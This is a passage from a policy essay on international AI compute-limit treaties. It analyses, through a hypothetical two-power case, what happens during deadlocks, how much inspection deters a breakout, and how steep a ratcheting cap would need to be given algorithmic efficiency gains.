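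Informal adherence starts from the same number. The governments of X and Y promise to stay within 50 and 35 units, and might persuade the smaller members to join them. But a promise between governments doesn't bind their companies, so each government would need to back it with domestic law, as the EU did for Kyoto targets that were not yet in force. If the inspectors leave, X cannot tell whether Y's data centers are being used to train models or serve customers, and a single disputed intelligence estimate could end the arrangement.

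### How much time inspectors buy

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. Overtaking takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. The time shrinks even though the capability gap stays the same, because Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months.

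Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. Let C be a country's payoff from cooperation, T its payoff from a successful breakout and R its payoff from an open race, which follows if the other side catches it in time. If monitors would detect a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, and there are w months in which a response still helps, they catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cooperation pays at least as well as cheating if

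m × w ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

With Gan's illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for C, 3.2 for T and 1.0 for R, the right-hand side is 0.383, so the countries need only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. But if w halves, m must double. After two years, the countries need about twice as much monitoring as at the start, and in Gan's example that much monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Cooperation becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months, about halfway through the three-year deadlock between X and Y. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would also run past that point.

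Cooperation depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it holds through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart is too close for a breakout to succeed. At twice the cost, cooperation cannot begin. The cost matters even more between countries with nearly equal compute, and Y has almost as many chips as X. Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. An agreement between two such countries would be impossible at the original monitoring cost but possible at half of it.

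The exact months deserve little weight, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. The direction of the result seems more reliable. Under lapse and informal adherence, inspectors leave just as the members need more monitoring. In Gan's model, a freeze on the number of chips would keep the time to respond from shrinking, although in practice better training methods would presumably still shorten it.

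### Provisional application needs a finished text

While X and Y disagree about the new shares, they have nothing to apply provisionally. If the treaty has no other default, the limits lapse, just as they would without a clause on provisional application.

Suppose the members agree after two years. Training has become eight times as efficient, so they set the new cap at 12.5 units, which restores the original level of effective compute. They give 45% to X, 40% to Y and 15% to the rest. Their parliaments then need a year to ratify the deal. Under rollover, the old 100 units would stay legal during that year. Provisional application would bring the new cap into force a year earlier, cutting the legal total by seven eighths. It would cover only the third year, and any member could normally end it by notice.

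States may apply part of a treaty provisionally, so X and Y could agree on the new total and apply it while they argue about the shares. They would still need an agreed text, but a much shorter one.

### Keeping the total while the shares are in dispute

If the cap continues without shares, the members can race to use it up, as the krill fleets may have begun to do. Together their chips can do 1,000 units a year, so they would use up the 100 units in about five weeks. X would get 50, Y 45 and the smaller members 5. Y would have the 45 units it asked for without conceding anything, and the smaller members would lose two thirds of their share. Every member would also have a reason to buy more chips for next year's race, which would make a breakout easier.

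Keeping the old shares until the members agree on new ones prevents the race, but it rewards X for refusing to negotiate. The treaty could reduce that reward by releasing only 90% of each old share during a deadlock. This resembles the 90% guarantee on the Ganges, except that the cut would apply to every member. X would have 45 units, Y 31.5 and the smaller members together 13.5, and 10 units would stay unused until the members reached a deal.

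X now loses 5 units by waiting and Y loses 3.5. If each unit is worth the same to both, Nash's formula moves the settlement by half the difference, or 0.75 units, from X to Y. The holdback therefore gives both sides a reason to settle but hardly changes the terms. Drafters who wanted to favor latecomers more could let the shares move each year toward a formula based on population or economic output. They would have to agree on that formula when they signed, and IMF members have argued over theirs for years.

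### Inspectors under a separate agreement

The members could put the inspectors under a separate treaty with no end date and its own budget. Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide the contents of their draft among several agreements. Nuclear arms control works that way, with separate treaties to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, stop the spread of weapons and limit the American and Soviet arsenals. *How to Catch a GPU (2026)* compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that four focus on verification and leave the threshold open. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two countries could do this before agreeing on any cap.

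In the hypothetical case, standing inspections would help most if the limits lapsed. X could see that Y was training with 60 units, say, and respond to that instead of preparing for the 450 that Y might be using. Informal adherence would be much easier to sustain for the same reason. When the members agreed on a new cap, inspectors would already know where the chips were.

A government may well object to admitting inspectors when there is no limit to inspect. Gan's model includes only the financial cost of monitoring, but Gan also cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. The members could reduce that risk during a lapse by limiting inspectors to counting chips and recording the largest training runs. Each side would still learn a good deal about the other that it could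 otherwise learn only by spying. A member could also withdraw from the inspection treaty, but the others would take that as a warning.

### Who may change the number

The cap might stay up to date if a technical body could adjust it without unanimity. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly provides for this. Under Article XIV, a technical secretariat may change definitions and methods, presumably including the thresholds, with a majority vote of an executive council. Amending the treaty itself is harder, since an amendment recommended by the council passes only if no member rejects it within 90 days.

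A majority rule may change less than it seems to when there are only two large members. Suppose votes follow the shares:

- Any threshold above 50% gives X a veto, because Y and the smaller members together hold only half of the votes.
- Any threshold above 65% gives Y a veto as well, because X and the smaller members together hold 65%.

With a two-thirds majority, X and Y could each still block a change, and only the smaller members would lose their veto. With a 60% threshold, X and the smaller members could outvote Y, but then Y would probably not sign.

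Experts, rather than governments, could vote. Nine scientists might decide by a two-thirds majority how much more efficient training had become, and the treaty would convert their answer into a new cap. Inspections could supply the evidence they would need. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body may test models trained with declared amounts of compute, which would show what each amount can now achieve.

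Finke warns that governments may disagree with an expert council about which risks matter and how cautious to be, and may see its power as a loss of sovereignty. This objection is strong if the experts have to decide whether AI has become safe enough to relax the limit. It is weaker if they only measure efficiency, because governments have already decided what should follow from each result. It would still apply, though, since the measurement would determine how much X and Y could train.

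### How steep a ratchet would have to be

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a ratchet keeps effective compute level only if the yearly cut is

cut = 1 − 2^(−12/h)

If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the cap would have to fall by about 65% a year to keep effective compute constant. A 20% cut would still let effective compute grow quickly, because efficiency nearly triples each year.

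| Years of deadlock | Frozen cap: legal units | Effective | 20% ratchet: legal units | Effective | 65% ratchet: legal units | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 283 | 80 | 226 | 35 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 800 | 64 | 512 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 2,260 | 51 | 1,160 | 4.4 | 100 |

After three years of 20% cuts under the ratchet, the members could still use about 11.6 times as much effective compute as at the start, about half what a frozen cap would have allowed.

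The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Its central estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The cut needed is 84% at the low end of that interval and 44% at the high end. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of building a model, and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning.

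Other estimates differ even more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the halving time at roughly 13 months for small training runs of a fixed size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match earlier models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

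| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly cut that keeps effective compute level | Effective compute after three 20% cuts (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 1.9 times | 47% | 350 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded to 8 months | 2.8 times | 65% | 1,160 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 83% | 11,100 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 times | 94% | 210,000 |

MIRI's figures may overstate how quickly a cap would become outdated. Developers can train small models on the output of larger ones, and a cap would leave them fewer large models to use. But Epoch AI's evidence that progress has accelerated suggests a ratchet based on data up to 2023 would be too slow.

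Efficiency gains seem to depend on the size of training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of training run size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* traces most of the measured gain to two changes, mainly the switch from older networks to the transformer, and finds much less progress at small scales. If a falling cap pushed developers toward small runs, annual cuts of 65% could be too deep. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every 13 months, those cuts would reduce effective compute from 100 to about 30 in three years.

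That seems unlikely to happen soon under a limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Three 65% cuts would lower 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4.4 × 10²². *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that at an even smaller scale, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the transformer alone made training 352 times as efficient. It also describes progress as long periods of small refinements with rare large jumps. A fixed yearly cut would therefore be too steep in most years and far too shallow in a year with a breakthrough. The best argument for giving experts a role is that they could adjust the cut to measured progress.

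### Would a steep ratchet drive members out?

After three years of 65% cuts, X could legally use 2.2 units. Y's chips could still supply 450, so if Y broke out, it could do about 200 times as much training as X, compared with nine times under rollover and 18 times under the 20% ratchet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* argues that an AI agreement's stability depends largely on how much the first country to defect would gain. By that standard, a steep ratchet makes the treaty less stable every year, even though it keeps effective compute at the level the members wanted.

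The members could prevent this by shutting down chips at the same rate as they cut training. But then they would also lose the AI services those chips provide, which might give them a stronger reason to leave. They could instead pay for more inspections as the cap fell, or stop the ratchet at a floor.

A 20% ratchet is much easier to accept. Over three years, X's companies would lose about half of their permitted training, while better methods made the rest 22.6 times as productive. That seems unlikely to drive anyone out of the agreement, but almost as unlikely to contain a dangerous technology. Halving the cap each year falls in between. After three years, the members would have 12.5 units and about 2.8 times the original effective compute, and a breakout would give Y 72 times as much training as X.

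Under the ratchet, X can no longer keep its 50 units by refusing to talk. But a member that wanted less training than the treaty originally allowed could block a deal and let the cuts accumulate, much as opponents of whaling have been able to preserve the zero catch limit. The member gains only if the cuts outpace improvements in efficiency. With cuts of 65% a year and a halving time of eight months, it would get no more restraint than the original treaty provided.

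### Legislatures and states that leave

Legislatures may refuse to let an international limit change without their approval. A fixed schedule largely meets this concern, because lawmakers can see the figures of 80, 64 and 51 units when they ratify the treaty. Cuts set by experts are harder to accept in advance. The treaty could limit the experts to a range, such as 20% to 65% a year, and require ratification for any cut outside it. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments offer a precedent, since they bind its members without new ratification. But if the legislature of X or Y rejects even a range, the treaty will have to start with a fixed schedule or no ratchet.

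No default can keep a state in the treaty if it is determined to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a large AI data center so far, so that members can leave in time if a country outside the treaty starts building one. Four months' notice does less to protect X from Y, which already has the chips. Scher and colleagues' twelve months would give X longer to react, if Y respected the notice period.

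The default still affects how Y leaves. Under lapse, Y only has to wait for the deadline. Under rollover or a ratchet, Y has to give notice or break the treaty while inspectors are watching, and either damages its reputation. Finke thinks reputation would be the main reason for great powers to comply if they could not switch off each other's chips.

X also needs to threaten a response that Y believes it would carry out. Gan shows that a country will restart its own development only if regaining its position is worth the added cost and danger. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of the danger, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible after about six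 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Until then, X would need another way to penalize Y for leaving, such as sanctions or a ban on chip exports.
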